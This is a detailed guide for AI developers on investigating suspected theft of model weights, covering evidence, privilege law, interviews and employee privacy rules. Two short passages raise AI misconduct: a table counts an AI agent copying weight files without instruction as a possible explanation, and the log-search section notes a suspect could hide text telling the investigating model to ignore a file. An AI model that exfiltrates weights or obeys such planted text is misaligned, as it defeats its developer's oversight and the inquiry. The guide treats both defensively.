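Metadata, the information a computer stores about a file, can later matter as evidence. When FBI agents visited Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter colleague of Alzabarah's, in October 2018, he gave them an invoice for work he had supposedly done in 2015 and 2016. The file's metadata showed that someone had created it that same day, according to BuzzFeed News' *How Saudi Arabia Infiltrated Twitter*. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors had brought the charge over the invoice in the wrong place, as Bloomberg Government reports in *Supreme Court Sides With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight* (2026). The ruling did not cast doubt on the metadata.

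### How an administrator can ruin evidence

An administrator can accidentally destroy evidence in minutes. Opening files on the suspect's laptop can change the dates that show when the suspect last used them. Logging in as the suspect mixes the administrator's actions with the suspect's in the account's records. Deleting the account may also delete its mailbox and stored files, so the administrator should disable it instead. IT staff who routinely wipe departing employees' laptops for reuse may erase the best evidence before they hear about the case.

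Switching a machine off erases its working memory, which may contain encryption keys or a running program that exists nowhere else. Some rented cloud servers lose their temporary storage too. It is usually safer to disconnect the machine from the network, leave it running and call an examiner. For a cloud server, the administrator can save a snapshot of the disks before changing anything, though it may not include the working memory.

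Sometimes the team can't both cut off access and preserve evidence. If weights are leaving through a server and nobody can block the connection, the administrator should shut the server down, even if that destroys evidence in its memory. They should write down the time, the reason for the shutdown and what was on the screen, and photograph the screen if they can.

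## Running the investigation: confidentiality, lawyers and interviews

Once the copying has stopped and the records are safe, the response team can work out who did what and why, which may take weeks. The findings may lead to a dismissal or end up in court, so the team needs a written plan before it reads anyone's messages.

### Planning the inquiry

The plan starts with a one-page scope that lists the questions to answer, the systems investigators may search and the deadline for their report. For the engineer whose account read a weight file at two in the morning, the questions might be which weight files the account has read in the past 90 days, where the data went and who was using the account. If an investigator looking for the transfer comes across messages about a colleague's drinking, the scope requires them to ask the employment lawyer before reading further.

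Investigators who start with a suspect tend to notice whatever evidence fits their suspicion, as they did with Wen Ho Lee. Richards Heuer, a veteran CIA analyst, recommended listing every plausible explanation and looking for evidence against each one, because the same fact often fits several explanations. The table applies this method to the engineer's case.

| Explanation | What investigators might find if it is true | What would count against it |
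|---|---|---|
| Theft | A destination outside the company; attempts to hide the copy | The copy sits on a team machine under its usual name |
| Carelessness | An experiment that needed the file | A disguised file or altered logs |
| Stolen account | A login from an unfamiliar device | Camera footage of the engineer working at the device |
| AI agent acting on its own | An agent's record of the copy, with no instruction to make it | An instruction from the engineer to copy the file |
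| Planned disclosure of wrongdoing | Earlier safety complaints; contact with a regulator | An offer to sell the file |

The team should also keep a list of everyone who knows about the case, what they know and the date they found out. If the story leaks, the team can use the list to narrow down the source. The team should keep the case file in storage that neither the suspect nor the suspect's close colleagues administer, and log who opens it.

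Investigators often need help from people who can't know the reason. They can give a true but broad explanation, such as "we are reviewing access to model storage this month", and then review the whole team's access so that the explanation is accurate. If someone asks whether a colleague is under investigation, the answer should be that security staff never discuss such matters, whether or not there is a case. Staff who later learned that investigators had lied to them, for example by inventing a software upgrade, would have reason to doubt the company's other statements, even if the lie had worked for a week or two.

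A decision log records what the team decided and when, the facts it relied on, and the alternatives it rejected. Members should assume that the suspect's lawyer may read it, and leave out jokes and guesses about character.

### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Keeping an inquiry secret makes it harder for a suspect to destroy evidence or agree on a story with friends. It also protects an innocent suspect's reputation and lets witnesses speak without fear of a colleague's anger. In a weights case, the technical details need protection too. If a report disclosed that an alarm went off after 100 gigabytes had been transferred out, the next thief would know to take less than that, and a description of where the copy came from might reveal a poorly guarded storage system.

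Secrecy does more harm the longer it lasts. Colleagues notice that someone is absent and guess at the reason, often imagining something worse than the truth. The few people who know about the case tend to share the same assumptions, and nobody else can correct them. The suspect may have a simple explanation for the transfer but doesn't know to offer it.

A developer can limit these harms by assigning someone outside the inquiry, such as a lawyer from another department, to argue for innocent explanations. It can also set a date by which investigators must hear the suspect's side or justify a further delay in writing. If police ask for more time, the general counsel can record their request as the reason for the delay.

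### Hewlett-Packard's hunt for a leak

In 2005 and 2006, reporters were getting confidential information from the boardroom of the computer maker Hewlett-Packard (HP). Patricia Dunn, the board's chair, started two inquiries to find the source, and the second identified a director. By then, the investigators had obtained private phone records of directors and journalists by pretexting, which means getting someone's records by deceit, such as by impersonating them to a phone company.

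*Hewlett-Packard's Pretexting Scandal* (2006), the record of a House Committee on Energy and Commerce hearing, also describes investigators following people and inventing a disgruntled employee to deceive a reporter. They tried to plant tracing software through the reporter's email and considered putting spies in newsrooms.

Dunn testified that she had asked for assurances that the inquiry was legal and had received them. Kevin Hunsaker, the company lawyer responsible for ethics investigations, ran the second inquiry and reported to the general counsel, Ann Baskins. When a former director complained, HP's outside lawyer, Larry Sonsini, asked Hunsaker and Baskins what they had done. Relying on their answers, he wrote back to the former director that the process was "well done and within legal limits". HP's board then asked Sonsini to investigate, and he told the board that he could not confirm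 the methods were legal.

The subcommittee's chairman said the only legal opinion in the documents came from the private investigator's own lawyer, and that a law clerk had written it. Dunn recalled another memo, which HP had not handed over.

Some of HP's security staff had objected at the time. According to eWeek's *HP Scandal Goes to Washington*, Vince Nye questioned the legality and ethics of pretexting in an email to Hunsaker, who was running the inquiry, and Fred Adler urged executives to stop. Adler testified that his manager raised the concerns with company lawyers, who assured the staff that everything met legal standards. Dunn had suggested hiring an outside firm for the second inquiry, but she said Baskins felt strongly that Hunsaker should do it.

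Dunn, two other directors and at least three senior executives lost their positions over the affair, according to *Fingers point elsewhere in hearing on HP scandal* (Gordon, 2006). California charged Dunn, Hunsaker and three others with felonies, according to *Dunn, 4 Others Charged in HP Scandal* (Burt, 2006). In March 2007 a judge dismissed the case against Dunn and agreed to drop the charges against Hunsaker and two of the investigators once they had done community service.

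HP paid $14.5 million to settle California's civil claims. Of that, $13.5 million went into a fund for investigating and prosecuting privacy crimes, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *HP to pay $14.5 million settlement in ‘pretexting’ scandal* (2006). HP also had to strengthen oversight of its investigations for five years, as CRN's *HP Settles California 'Pretexting' Charges, Pays $14.5 Million* reports. The settlement included no finding of liability, according to a company statement on ecoustics.

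An AI developer could be tempted to use similar methods, because it has more to lose from a stolen model than HP had from a newspaper story. A lawyer outside the inquiry should approve each unusual method in writing before investigators use it. Staff who object should be able to go to someone who has the power to stop the work and doesn't report to the people running it. Investigators need the suspect's consent or a lawful order to get records from the suspect's phone company or personal cloud account.

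### Legal privilege in the United States

Two protections in American law can allow a developer to withhold parts of an inquiry from an opponent in litigation. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a lawyer and a client made for legal advice. The work-product doctrine covers documents that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation. An opponent can obtain some work product by showing that it has a substantial need for the material and can't get the equivalent another way without undue hardship, but courts protect a lawyer's own thoughts and theories much more strongly. The leading cases concern bribery, fraud and data breaches rather than model weights.

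The main case on company inquiries is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). Accountants had found that a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug company, had paid foreign officials to win business. The general counsel sent managers a questionnaire, and he and outside lawyers interviewed 86 current and former employees. The tax authorities demanded the answers and interview notes. An appeals court had limited attorney-client privilege to senior people who could act on the lawyers' advice, but the Supreme Court rejected that limit because junior employees often have the facts a lawyer needs. A storage engineer's answers to an AI developer's lawyer can therefore be privileged.

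Privilege does not cover the facts themselves. If a log records a terabyte leaving the network, a company can't keep the log from a court by emailing it to a lawyer. Tax officials were still free to question Upjohn's employees, and had already interviewed about 25 of them.

Seven of the people interviewed in Upjohn had already left the company, and the Supreme Court did not decide whether the privilege covers interviews with former employees. This is one more reason to review a departing researcher's transfers quickly, while the company can still question the researcher as an employee.

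*In re Kellogg Brown & Root, Inc.* (2014), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, addressed whether attorney-client privilege covers an internal inquiry with more than one purpose. Harry Barko, who had worked for the defence contractor KBR, accused it of defrauding the government over contracts in Iraq and asked for the records of its internal inquiry. A trial judge ordered KBR to hand them over because it had conducted the inquiry to comply with regulations and would have done so even without needing legal advice. The appeals court disagreed, holding that the privilege applies if legal advice was "one of the significant purposes" of the inquiry, even if regulations also required it.

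The court also found that privilege applies to in-house lawyers as much as to outside ones, and that non-lawyers can conduct privileged interviews if lawyers direct them. In a 2015 ruling in the same dispute, it held that KBR had not given up its protection by using the material to prepare a witness and then mentioning the inquiry in a court filing, according to Faegre Baker Daniels' *Appeals Court Decision Protects Attorney-Client Privilege in Internal Investigation*.

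A developer may also want to use the findings to discipline someone. The Sixth Circuit's *In re FirstEnergy Corporation* (2025) suggests that doing so need not forfeit the privilege. FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, and its board had hired two law firms to investigate after prosecutors linked the company to a bribery scheme. A trial judge ordered the company to release the results, partly because it had used them for business decisions, including decisions about staff. The appeals court overturned the order, holding that the privilege depends on whether the company sought legal advice, whatever it later did with that advice.

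Courts elsewhere may take a narrower view of communications with mixed purposes. The Supreme Court could have given guidance in 2023 but did not, according to the column *Appeals court halts ‘shockwave’ attorney-client privilege ruling*.

### The Capital One report

Involving a law firm doesn't make a technical report confidential, as the American bank Capital One learned after a data breach in 2019. The bank already had a contract with the security firm Mandiant to investigate incidents. Four days after hiring a law firm, the bank signed an agreement for Mandiant to provide the same services on the same payment terms, but at the law firm's direction. Consumers who sued the bank asked for Mandiant's report.

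In the Eastern District of Virginia's *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation* (2020), a judge considered whether Mandiant's report was work product. Capital One had to show that litigation was a real likelihood when Mandiant wrote the report, and that Mandiant would not have written much the same report without that prospect. The bank easily met the first condition but failed the second.

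The judge treated the way the bank paid for the report and shared it as evidence that the bank needed it for ordinary business. The bank had paid Mandiant's original retainer as a "business critical" expense. When that ran out, it used its cybersecurity budget, then relabelled the payments as legal expenses. The report went to the law firm first, but about 50 employees, four regulators and the bank's accountant also received it.

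Capital One objected that the ruling would discourage companies from keeping an incident response firm on contract. The judge replied that companies could use different firms, different scopes of work or different teams. A small AI developer can still follow the sensible advice to sign up a forensic firm before an incident, and agree on prices and confidentiality in advance. But when a theft occurs, its lawyers should write a new scope of work for the questions they need answered.

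The hotel chain Marriott did something similar after a breach in 2018. IBM had worked on Marriott's security for years, but the company and its law firm signed a new statement of work with IBM for the investigation. In 2021 a court found IBM's report privileged, according to Lawfare's *Do the Legal Rules Governing the Confidentiality of Cyber Incident Response Undermine Cybersecurity?*.

### Running two tracks

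Some companies split the investigation in two to keep the lawyers' part confidential. On the operational track, the company's usual security staff or contractors find out how the loss happened, close the security gap and write an ordinary report, which the company expects to disclose if someone sues. On the legal track, a separate team answers the lawyers' questions, such as whether the evidence against the suspect would stand up in court. Its report goes only to the lawyers and the few people who need their advice.

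Lawfare's *What's Good for Litigation Isn't Necessarily Good for Cybersecurity* explains that a court approved this two-track method after a breach at the retailer Target. In 2021, a judge rejected the law firm Clark Hill's attempt to rely on it because there was too little evidence that a separate operational investigation had taken place. The operational track has to be a real investigation that produces its own findings.

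The second team costs money and gives more people access to secrets about the weights. The two teams may also reach different conclusions, which would help the suspect's lawyer. A bigger drawback is that useful knowledge can stay on the legal track. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) studied how lawyers try to keep the results of breach investigations confidential. According to Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022), they found that lawyers limit and shape what the company's staff and consultants write down, which often harms the company's security in the long run.

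When model weights are stolen, repairing the security should take priority. If the legal team discovers another way to copy the model, it should immediately send the operational team a short message containing only the facts. If engineers need a full written explanation to fix the weakness, they should have one, even if the company may later have to disclose it. A document disclosed in a lawsuit doesn't necessarily become public. The Capital One judge made the bank hand over its report under a protective order, which limits how the other side may use it.

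### Britain and the European Union

English law also has two protections, but they work differently. In *Three Rivers (No 5)* (2003), the Court of Appeal held that privilege for legal advice covers communications between lawyers and the employees authorised to seek their advice, so a company lawyer's interview with a junior engineer may fall outside this privilege, unlike under *Upjohn*. A separate privilege covers communications with witnesses and experts, but only if litigation was reasonably in prospect and was their dominant purpose, a stricter test than being one of several significant purposes. In *SFO v ENRC* (2018), the Court of Appeal accepted that an internal inquiry could qualify when a company reasonably expected prosecution.

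In England, communications with in-house lawyers generally have the same privilege as those with outside lawyers. In *Akzo Nobel* (2010), the European Union's top court held that privilege in European Commission competition investigations protects only communications with independent lawyers qualified in the European Economic Area, so messages to an in-house lawyer are not covered. National rules in other kinds of cases vary. A developer with staff in London and Paris should ask outside lawyers in each country about privilege before anyone takes interview notes, because a document that is privileged in California may not be privileged in England or France.

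### When to bring in outsiders

In an American case, independence is a better reason than privilege to hire outside lawyers, since KBR's in-house lawyers had the same privilege protection as outside lawyers. A developer should bring in an outside firm if the suspect is senior, if its own lawyers approved the suspected conduct or if the company may face prosecution. At FirstEnergy, one firm advised the company while another worked for an independent committee of the board. The developer may also need outside help if it lacks the skills to examine a phone or present technical evidence in court.

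Outside firms charge by the hour, need time to learn how the developer stores its models and may want copies of sensitive files. A forensic firm rarely needs the weights themselves, so the developer can supply file names, sizes and hash values and let the examiner inspect anything else on the developer's own machines. The contract should list forbidden methods and bar subcontracting without permission, because in HP's investigation phone records passed through a chain of small investigation firms.

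### The interview, step by step

Before the interview, investigators should review the suspect's past transfers and make sure the suspect's account can no longer be used to access model weights. The company usually needs only two people at the interview, an employment lawyer or trained investigator to ask the questions and another person to take notes. The suspect's manager should not attend, because the manager may be a witness. A research engineer can wait nearby to check technical answers. Local law may let the employee bring a companion or representative.

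The lawyer first explains that they represent the company, not the employee. They add that the conversation may be privileged, but that the privilege belongs to the company, which can share what the employee says with police or regulators without the employee's permission. American lawyers call this an *Upjohn* warning. The D.C. Circuit held that a company needs no "magic words" to make an inquiry privileged, but without the warning, an employee who reasonably believed the lawyer represented them might later try to stop the company from using the conversation. The lawyer may also ask the employee to keep the discussion confidential, within the limits set by labour and whistleblowing laws.

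The employee should sit nearest the door and know that they can take a break or leave. The interviewer should explain any real consequence of refusing to answer, after checking that the law allows it. The interviewer must not physically keep the employee in the room or threaten prosecution to get an answer.

Questions should start broad and become specific. The interviewer might first ask the engineer to describe the week, the machines they used and the AI agents they had running, and then ask whether anyone else could use their account. The next questions should cover the evidence without revealing it, such as whether the engineer has ever moved a checkpoint out of the main store. An engineer who moved one to finish an experiment will probably say so. The interviewer then shows the records one at a time, starting with the login, and asks the engineer to explain each. The interviewer can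 leave the destination of the transfer until last. If the engineer offers an innocent explanation, investigators should test it before deciding anything.

An interviewer who wants to examine an employee's personal phone or laptop should ask in writing and name the device, the files of interest and who will see them. The employee may refuse. If they agree, an examiner should copy the device before anyone deletes company files from it.

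The note-taker records the times, who was present, the warning, any breaks, the documents shown and the answers. The lawyer should keep their own impressions in a separate document. In *Upjohn*, the general counsel's notes included his beliefs about the importance of each answer, and the Supreme Court gave such notes especially strong protection. The company may need the factual note to justify a dismissal, and can ask the employee to correct it. An audio recording settles arguments about who said what, but it may be easier for an opponent to obtain, and some places require everyone's consent to record.

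### Research on interviews and false confessions

Most people are poor at spotting lies from someone's manner. In 2006, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of more than 200 studies and found that people judged correctly 54% of the time, when guessing would score 50%. Interviewers can do better by holding back evidence at first. In a study published the same year, Maria Hartwig and colleagues had 82 Swedish police trainees question people about a staged theft. Trainees who had learned to ask about the evidence before revealing it told liars from truth-tellers about 85% of the time, compared with 56% for the others.

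Pressure can lead innocent people to confess. In a 1996 experiment by Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel, students typed letters on a computer after being warned not to press a certain key. The computer then crashed, and the experimenter falsely accused each student of pressing it. 69% signed a confession, and 28% came to believe they had done it. When the students typed fast and a supposed witness claimed to have seen the mistake, all of them signed and 65% believed it. False evidence might similarly persuade an engineer who runs hundreds of scripts a week that one of them had copied a weight file, so interviewers should never invent evidence.

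Melissa Russano and colleagues tested two other tactics in 2005 by accusing both guilty and innocent students of cheating. The interviewer played down the seriousness of the alleged cheating, offered a deal, did both or did neither.

| Tactic | Guilty students who confessed | Innocent students who confessed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 46% | 6% |
| Offering a deal | 72% | 14% |
| Playing down the offence | 81% | 18% |
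| Both | 87% | 43% |

Pressure brought more confessions but made each one less reliable. In the earlier example of false alarms, a suspect with two independent warning signs had a 47% chance of being guilty. At the rates in the table, a confession would raise that chance to about 87% if investigators used neither tactic, but to only about 65% if they used both. Students accused of cheating risk much less than an engineer accused of stealing a model, so the rates could differ widely in a real case. Even so, a confession should include a detail that investigators can check and haven't already told the suspect, such as where the file is.

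### Using AI to search logs and messages

An AI model can read in an hour what would take an investigator months, and OpenAI has used its own models to help identify a suspect. Suppose a case involves 200,000 messages, of which 50 matter. A model that finds 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will pick out 45 relevant messages and about 2,000 irrelevant ones. That leaves investigators far less to read, but the five messages it missed could include one that clears the suspect.

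Checking a random sample of the rejected messages would probably not reveal the problem, because a sample of 2,000 would have about a 5% chance of including any of the five. Investigators can learn more by mixing in test messages whose relevance they already know, including some that support an innocent explanation, and counting how many the model finds. They should also run a separate search for evidence in the suspect's favour. A model told to look for theft may describe a joke or a routine backup as suspicious, so a person should read the original messages and some of the surrounding conversation before anyone relies on a summary.

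At an AI developer, the suspect may have worked on the model the investigators are using or on its logging system, and might be able to read their questions. The suspect could also hide text in a file that instructs the model to ignore the file. The team should use a model and logs that the suspect can't reach. It should also have a second model from a different source check the most important findings, if it can do so without sending secrets outside the company.

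The law on whether such work is confidential is still developing. In February 2026 a New York federal judge, Jed Rakoff, ruled that a defendant's exchanges with the consumer version of Anthropic's Claude were neither privileged nor work product. O'Melveny's *S.D.N.Y. First-of-its-Kind Ruling* (2026) explains that he ruled this way because the exchanges were not confidential and the defendant's lawyers had not directed them. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) cautions that the judge applied traditional principles and did not hold that using AI automatically gives up privilege. According to the law firm Steptoe, a federal court in Michigan reached the opposite result on work product for someone acting without a lawyer.

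A developer has the best chance of protection if a lawyer directs the search in writing and the model used for it runs on systems that keep the material confidential. The developer should also keep the investigators' questions and the model's answers out of training data, so that a future model can't repeat an accusation to the suspect's colleagues.

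## Privacy and employment law limits on searching and questioning staff

A developer needs a legal basis for reading an employee's messages, whether a person or an AI model reads them. In the United States, the main questions are who runs the system and whether staff knew the company might look. In Britain and the European Union, the employer must also show that it needed to look and that nothing less intrusive would have worked. The main court rulings involve supermarket cashiers, a sales engineer and a web developer, so applying them to stolen model weights takes some guesswork.

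The table gives the rules that usually apply to private employers. Details vary between EU countries, and a contract or union agreement can add limits anywhere.

| Act | US federal law | California | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read work messages | Usually lawful on company systems under a clear policy | Similar, but live interception needs everyone's consent | Must be necessary, proportionate and normally announced | As in the UK; works councils may have a say |
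| Open personal accounts or phones | Usually a crime without permission | Employer may ask for relevant content, but not account passwords | Usually a crime without permission | Usually a crime without permission |
| Record calls and interviews | One party's consent is enough | Everyone must consent if the conversation is confidential | Needs notice and a good reason | Varies; secret recording is a crime in Germany |
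| Hide a camera | Few limits on silent video | Banned in toilets and changing rooms; risky in private offices | Exceptional cases only | Serious suspicion, with a narrow place and time |
| Check someone's background | No advance consent for most misconduct inquiries | Similar exemption | Relevant checks only | Criminal records only where the law allows |
| Use a lie detector | Polygraph only, under strict conditions | Employer may ask but not require | No specific ban, but hard to justify | Very hard to justify |
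| Order silence | Narrow orders with a good reason | Same, plus state protection for talk about working conditions | Reasonable limits during an inquiry | Reasonable limits; staff can still consult representatives |
| Suspend | Few limits | Few limits | Brief, reviewed and normally paid | Normally paid; needs a good reason in Germany |
| Dismiss | Any lawful reason, or none | Same; final wages due at once | Fair reason and procedure for staff with enough service | Usually needs a good reason |

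### Reading work messages

Under the federal Wiretap Act, anyone who illegally intercepts a message in transit can go to prison for up to five years. An organisation can face a fine of up to $500,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy*. Employers usually rely on two exceptions in the U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023). One covers interception with the prior consent of one party to the message, and an employee who signed a clear monitoring policy has probably consented. The other lets a company that provides a communication service intercept messages when necessary to protect its rights or property.

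The Stored Communications Act, which covers messages already on a server, exempts access authorised by the service provider (U.S. Code, *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access*). A developer can therefore generally read stored email on its own server. If the developer rents its email or chat system, it should use the search tools its contract allows and name the system in its monitoring policy.

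California law is stricter about live monitoring. Everyone in a conversation must consent before a third party reads it in transit, and a suspect's agreement to the developer's policy does not provide consent from people outside the company. Investigators in California are therefore safer searching stored copies. The California Consumer Privacy Act has also applied fully to employees' data since January 2023. Companies it covers must tell staff what data they collect and why, and must limit its use to what is reasonably necessary and proportionate.

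Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO (2023), tells employers to have a clear purpose for monitoring, use the least intrusive means and tell workers about it. Employers must also write an impact assessment before any monitoring likely to pose a high risk to workers' rights. A theft inquiry that uses AI to search a researcher's messages would almost certainly require one. A developer can write most of the assessment in advance and add a page on the suspect, systems and dates when an incident occurs.

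The ICO's *Specific data protection considerations for different ways or methods of monitoring workers* gives an example similar to weight theft, in which a recruitment agency suspects that workers are passing commercial secrets to a competitor. The agency first uses itemised call records to narrow down the suspects, then limits any further monitoring to them. An AI developer could similarly start with storage logs, then examine the accounts that read the missing file, and open only messages from the days around the transfer.

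The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) imposes similar duties, and Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU. Employers can rarely rely on consent under either law, because an employee who fears for their job can't freely refuse. They usually rely on a "legitimate interest" instead, which they must weigh against the employee's rights. Protecting a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars is a legitimate interest, but the employer still has to justify each search.

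### Bărbulescu and the German keylogger

Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer in Bucharest, set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to communicate with customers. The company banned personal use of its computers. In July 2007 it recorded his messages for just over a week, then asked whether he had used the account privately. When he denied it, the company produced a 45-page transcript that included messages to his brother and fiancée about his health and sex life. It then dismissed him, and the Romanian courts upheld the dismissal.

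In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled by 11 votes to six that those courts had failed to protect his private life. They had not properly checked whether the company had warned him that it might read the contents of his messages, what specific reason it had for doing so, or whether it could have done something less intrusive. Courts must also consider how much the employer read, what it did with the results and what safeguards the employee had. The European court's rulings still bind Britain because the court is separate from the EU.

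A ban on private messages doesn't entitle an employer to read them. A developer should state in its policy that investigators may read the contents of work messages when they suspect theft, and list the systems this covers.

In Germany, section 26 of the Federal Data Protection Act also requires an employer to have documented facts that give reason to suspect an employee of a crime at work before using that employee's data to investigate it. The search must be necessary and proportionate. In 2023 the EU's top court cast doubt on a more general part of German employee data law, and it is unsettled how much of the rest survives, so the sensible course is to satisfy both the German rule and the GDPR.

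In 2017 the German Federal Labour Court applied the documented-suspicion rule to a web developer whose employer had installed a keylogger, a program that records every keystroke. The employer had announced that it would log internet traffic and the use of its systems. It dismissed him after the program, which also took regular screenshots, revealed that he had done some private work in office hours. The court refused to consider this evidence because the employer had no specific suspicion when it installed the program, and the dismissal failed.

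The documented-suspicion rule should not prevent a German office from logging who reads its weight files, since that is ordinary security. The rule would make it risky to record a whole team's screens because one member might be a thief. The records investigators keep when they open a case can also serve as the documents the rule requires.

German staff in workplaces with at least five employees can elect a works council, which represents them to management. The council has a right of co-determination over technology that can monitor behaviour or performance, so the employer needs its agreement or a decision from an arbitration panel before introducing it. Negotiations can take months, but a thief can copy a weight file out in two hours. A developer should therefore agree with the council in advance on what it logs, who may search the logs and when it may search secretly. The agreement can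 provide for telling only one named council member about an urgent search, so that the suspect doesn't find out.

### Personal accounts and phones

Investigators must not log into an employee's personal account, even if the work laptop has saved the password. Pure Power Boot Camp, an American fitness company, did this after a former employee left his Hotmail login details on its computer. In 2008 a federal court found that the company had broken the Stored Communications Act and largely barred it from using the emails in its lawsuit against him.

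Section 980 of California's Labor Code forbids employers to ask for the password to a personal account, which it defines broadly enough to include email and text messages. An employer may still ask for personal content, such as a researcher's messages with a particular buyer, if it reasonably believes the content is relevant to a misconduct inquiry. It can use that content only for the inquiry or a related proceeding.

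An employee suspected of stealing model weights may have a personal account with the AI developer's own chatbot. The company can probably read the conversations, but it promised the employee the same privacy as any other customer. Searching the account for a staff inquiry could break that promise, and in Europe it could also break the GDPR's rule against using personal data for a purpose incompatible with the one it was collected for. The company should treat the account as if another firm held it, unless the usual misuse checks it applies equally to every customer have flagged it.

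### Recording conversations and hiding cameras

Under federal law, an interviewer can record a conversation they take part in without telling the other person, unless they do it to commit a crime or a civil wrong. California requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation, and its *Penal Code section 632* sets a fine of up to $2,500 per violation, possible imprisonment, or both. Recording a mobile or cordless call requires everyone's consent even when the call is not confidential, according to the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA)*. The law firm Paul Hastings explains that the California Supreme Court has applied this rule to people on the call as well as to eavesdroppers.

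If an investigator in Texas interviews a researcher in San Francisco by phone, it is safest to follow California's rule. The interviewer should ask for consent at the start and again once the recording is running, so that the recording includes the answer. In Germany, secretly recording a private conversation is punishable by up to three years in prison.

Recording sound also makes a hidden camera much riskier legally in the United States. The federal Wiretap Act covers private speech but not silent video, so a camera that records only video avoids most of the federal risk. California bans employers from filming in toilets and changing rooms. Its Supreme Court considered an ordinary office in *Hernandez v. Hillsides* (2009). A home for abused children had hidden a camera there to find out who was viewing pornography on an office computer at night, and the two women who worked in the office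 sued. The court found that the home had intruded on their privacy but was not liable, because it had a serious reason, switched the camera on only after hours and never recorded them.

The European Court of Human Rights took a similar approach in *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019). A supermarket manager had found monthly losses that grew from about €8,000 to nearly €25,000. The company told staff about the visible cameras it installed at the exits, but not about the hidden ones over the tills. After ten days of hidden filming, it dismissed 14 employees for theft. The court ruled by 14 votes to three that Spain had not violated the employees' right to privacy, because the losses were serious, the company reasonably suspected several people of acting together, and it had filmed a public area for a short time. The court warned that a slight suspicion would not justify secret filming.

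OpenAI could probably defend its conference room camera under both rulings if it recorded no sound. The company had found a recorder, so it had a specific reason to film one room for a short time. Secretly filming a researcher's desk for three months because of one odd log entry would be much harder to defend.

In Britain, employers can justify covert monitoring only in exceptional cases, such as detecting suspected crime or gross misconduct, according to the law firm Wiggin. The employer must first assess the impact and use the results only for the intended purpose. BCLP's *Watching employers watching their workers* adds that the regulator wants company policies to explain when covert monitoring might take place. This gives staff general notice without revealing a particular camera.

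### Background checks and lie detectors

The Fair Credit Reporting Act normally requires American employers to get an employee's written permission before buying a background report from an outside firm. In 2003 Congress exempted many reports on suspected misconduct at work, because asking permission would warn the suspect. The exemption applies only if the employer limits sharing of the report to its agents, the authorities and others the law allows. If the employer dismisses the employee partly because of the report, it must give them a summary but need not name its sources.

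The exemption does not cover inquiries into creditworthiness, so investigators who think debt led an engineer to sell weights still need the engineer's permission to buy a credit report. In the EU, a private employer may handle data on criminal convictions only where the law specifically allows it. In Britain, it is a crime to make an employee request their own police record and hand it over.

The federal Employee Polygraph Protection Act bans most private employers from using lie detectors, with an exception for investigations of economic loss. *Subpart B—Exemptions*, in the online federal regulations (eCFR), confirms that this exception covers misappropriation of trade secrets. The exception allows only polygraphs, which measure bodily signs such as pulse and breathing. The employer must be investigating a specific incident and have a reasonable suspicion of the particular employee, who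 must have had access to the stolen property.

Permission to open a weight file is not enough to establish reasonable suspicion, though unusual access can count towards it. The regulations give the example of an employee who is allowed to open a jewellery safe from 9 a.m. but opens it at 7:30. Reading a weight file at 2 a.m. would be weaker grounds for suspicion, because AI researchers often work at night. A company also can't polygraph its staff to find out whether a theft has happened, so an alert with no confirmed loss would not justify a test.

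The employer must give the suspect a signed statement at least 48 hours before a polygraph test, not counting weekends and holidays. The statement must describe the loss and the suspect's access, and explain in detail why the employer suspects them. This makes a polygraph a poor tool early in an inquiry, because investigators would have to reveal evidence they may want to hold back for the interview.

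Employees can stop a polygraph test at any time. The eCFR's *Subpart C—Restrictions on Polygraph Usage Under Exemptions* bars employers from punishing someone for the result, or for refusing the test, without additional evidence. California also forbids private employers from requiring employees to take a test to keep their jobs.

An AI developer that used a model to judge honesty from a recorded interview could well breach the American ban on employers' use of lie detectors, which covers voice stress analysers and similar devices. The ban's exception for investigating economic loss would not apply. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned most AI systems that infer workers' emotions from their faces or voices.

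### Ordering silence

The National Labor Relations Act gives most private-sector employees in the United States, but not supervisors, the right to discuss their working conditions with each other, even without a union. An order not to discuss an inquiry can violate this right, for example if it stops an engineer from telling colleagues about being questioned for five hours.

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the act, has repeatedly changed its position on whether employers can require silence during investigations. In 2015 it required employers to justify secrecy case by case. Four years later it held that rules requiring silence during an investigation were presumptively lawful, as the NLRB's *Board Approves Greater Confidentiality in Workplace Investigations* (2019) explains. The board ended that presumption in *Stericycle, Inc. and Teamsters Local 628* (2023). A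 work rule is now presumptively unlawful if an employee could reasonably read it as restricting their rights. The employer can defend the rule by proving that it serves a legitimate and substantial interest that a narrower rule could not protect.

The National Labor Relations Board may overturn *Stericycle*. Crystal Carey, the board's general counsel, who decides which cases to prosecute, confirms in *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities* (2026) that she has asked the board to do so, but she tells regional offices to apply existing law in the meantime. Republicans have held a 3-1 majority on the board since August, and on September 23 that majority reversed its first union-friendly precedent, in a case about abusive conduct, according to Mondaq's *Workplace Civility*. *Stericycle* was still a target for reversal on November 19, according to The Legal 500's *New NLRB Initiatives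 Signal Shifting Enforcement Priorities Under GC Carey* (2026), which advises employers to keep following precedents that the board has not overturned.

Enforcement has already softened, and regional offices may now drop some cases about rules that a company never enforced, according to Mondaq's *No Harm, No Foul?*. This helps little if a company disciplines a witness for talking, because it has then enforced its rule. In March 2026, the board's advice division concluded that a company had lawfully dismissed an employee for posting a password-protected link to a confidential business meeting. Mondaq's *Loosening The Reins?* notes that such advice does not bind the board. By the division's reasoning, an employee who posts a link to a theft inquiry's case file would probably lose protection, while one who complains about how investigators treated them would probably keep it.

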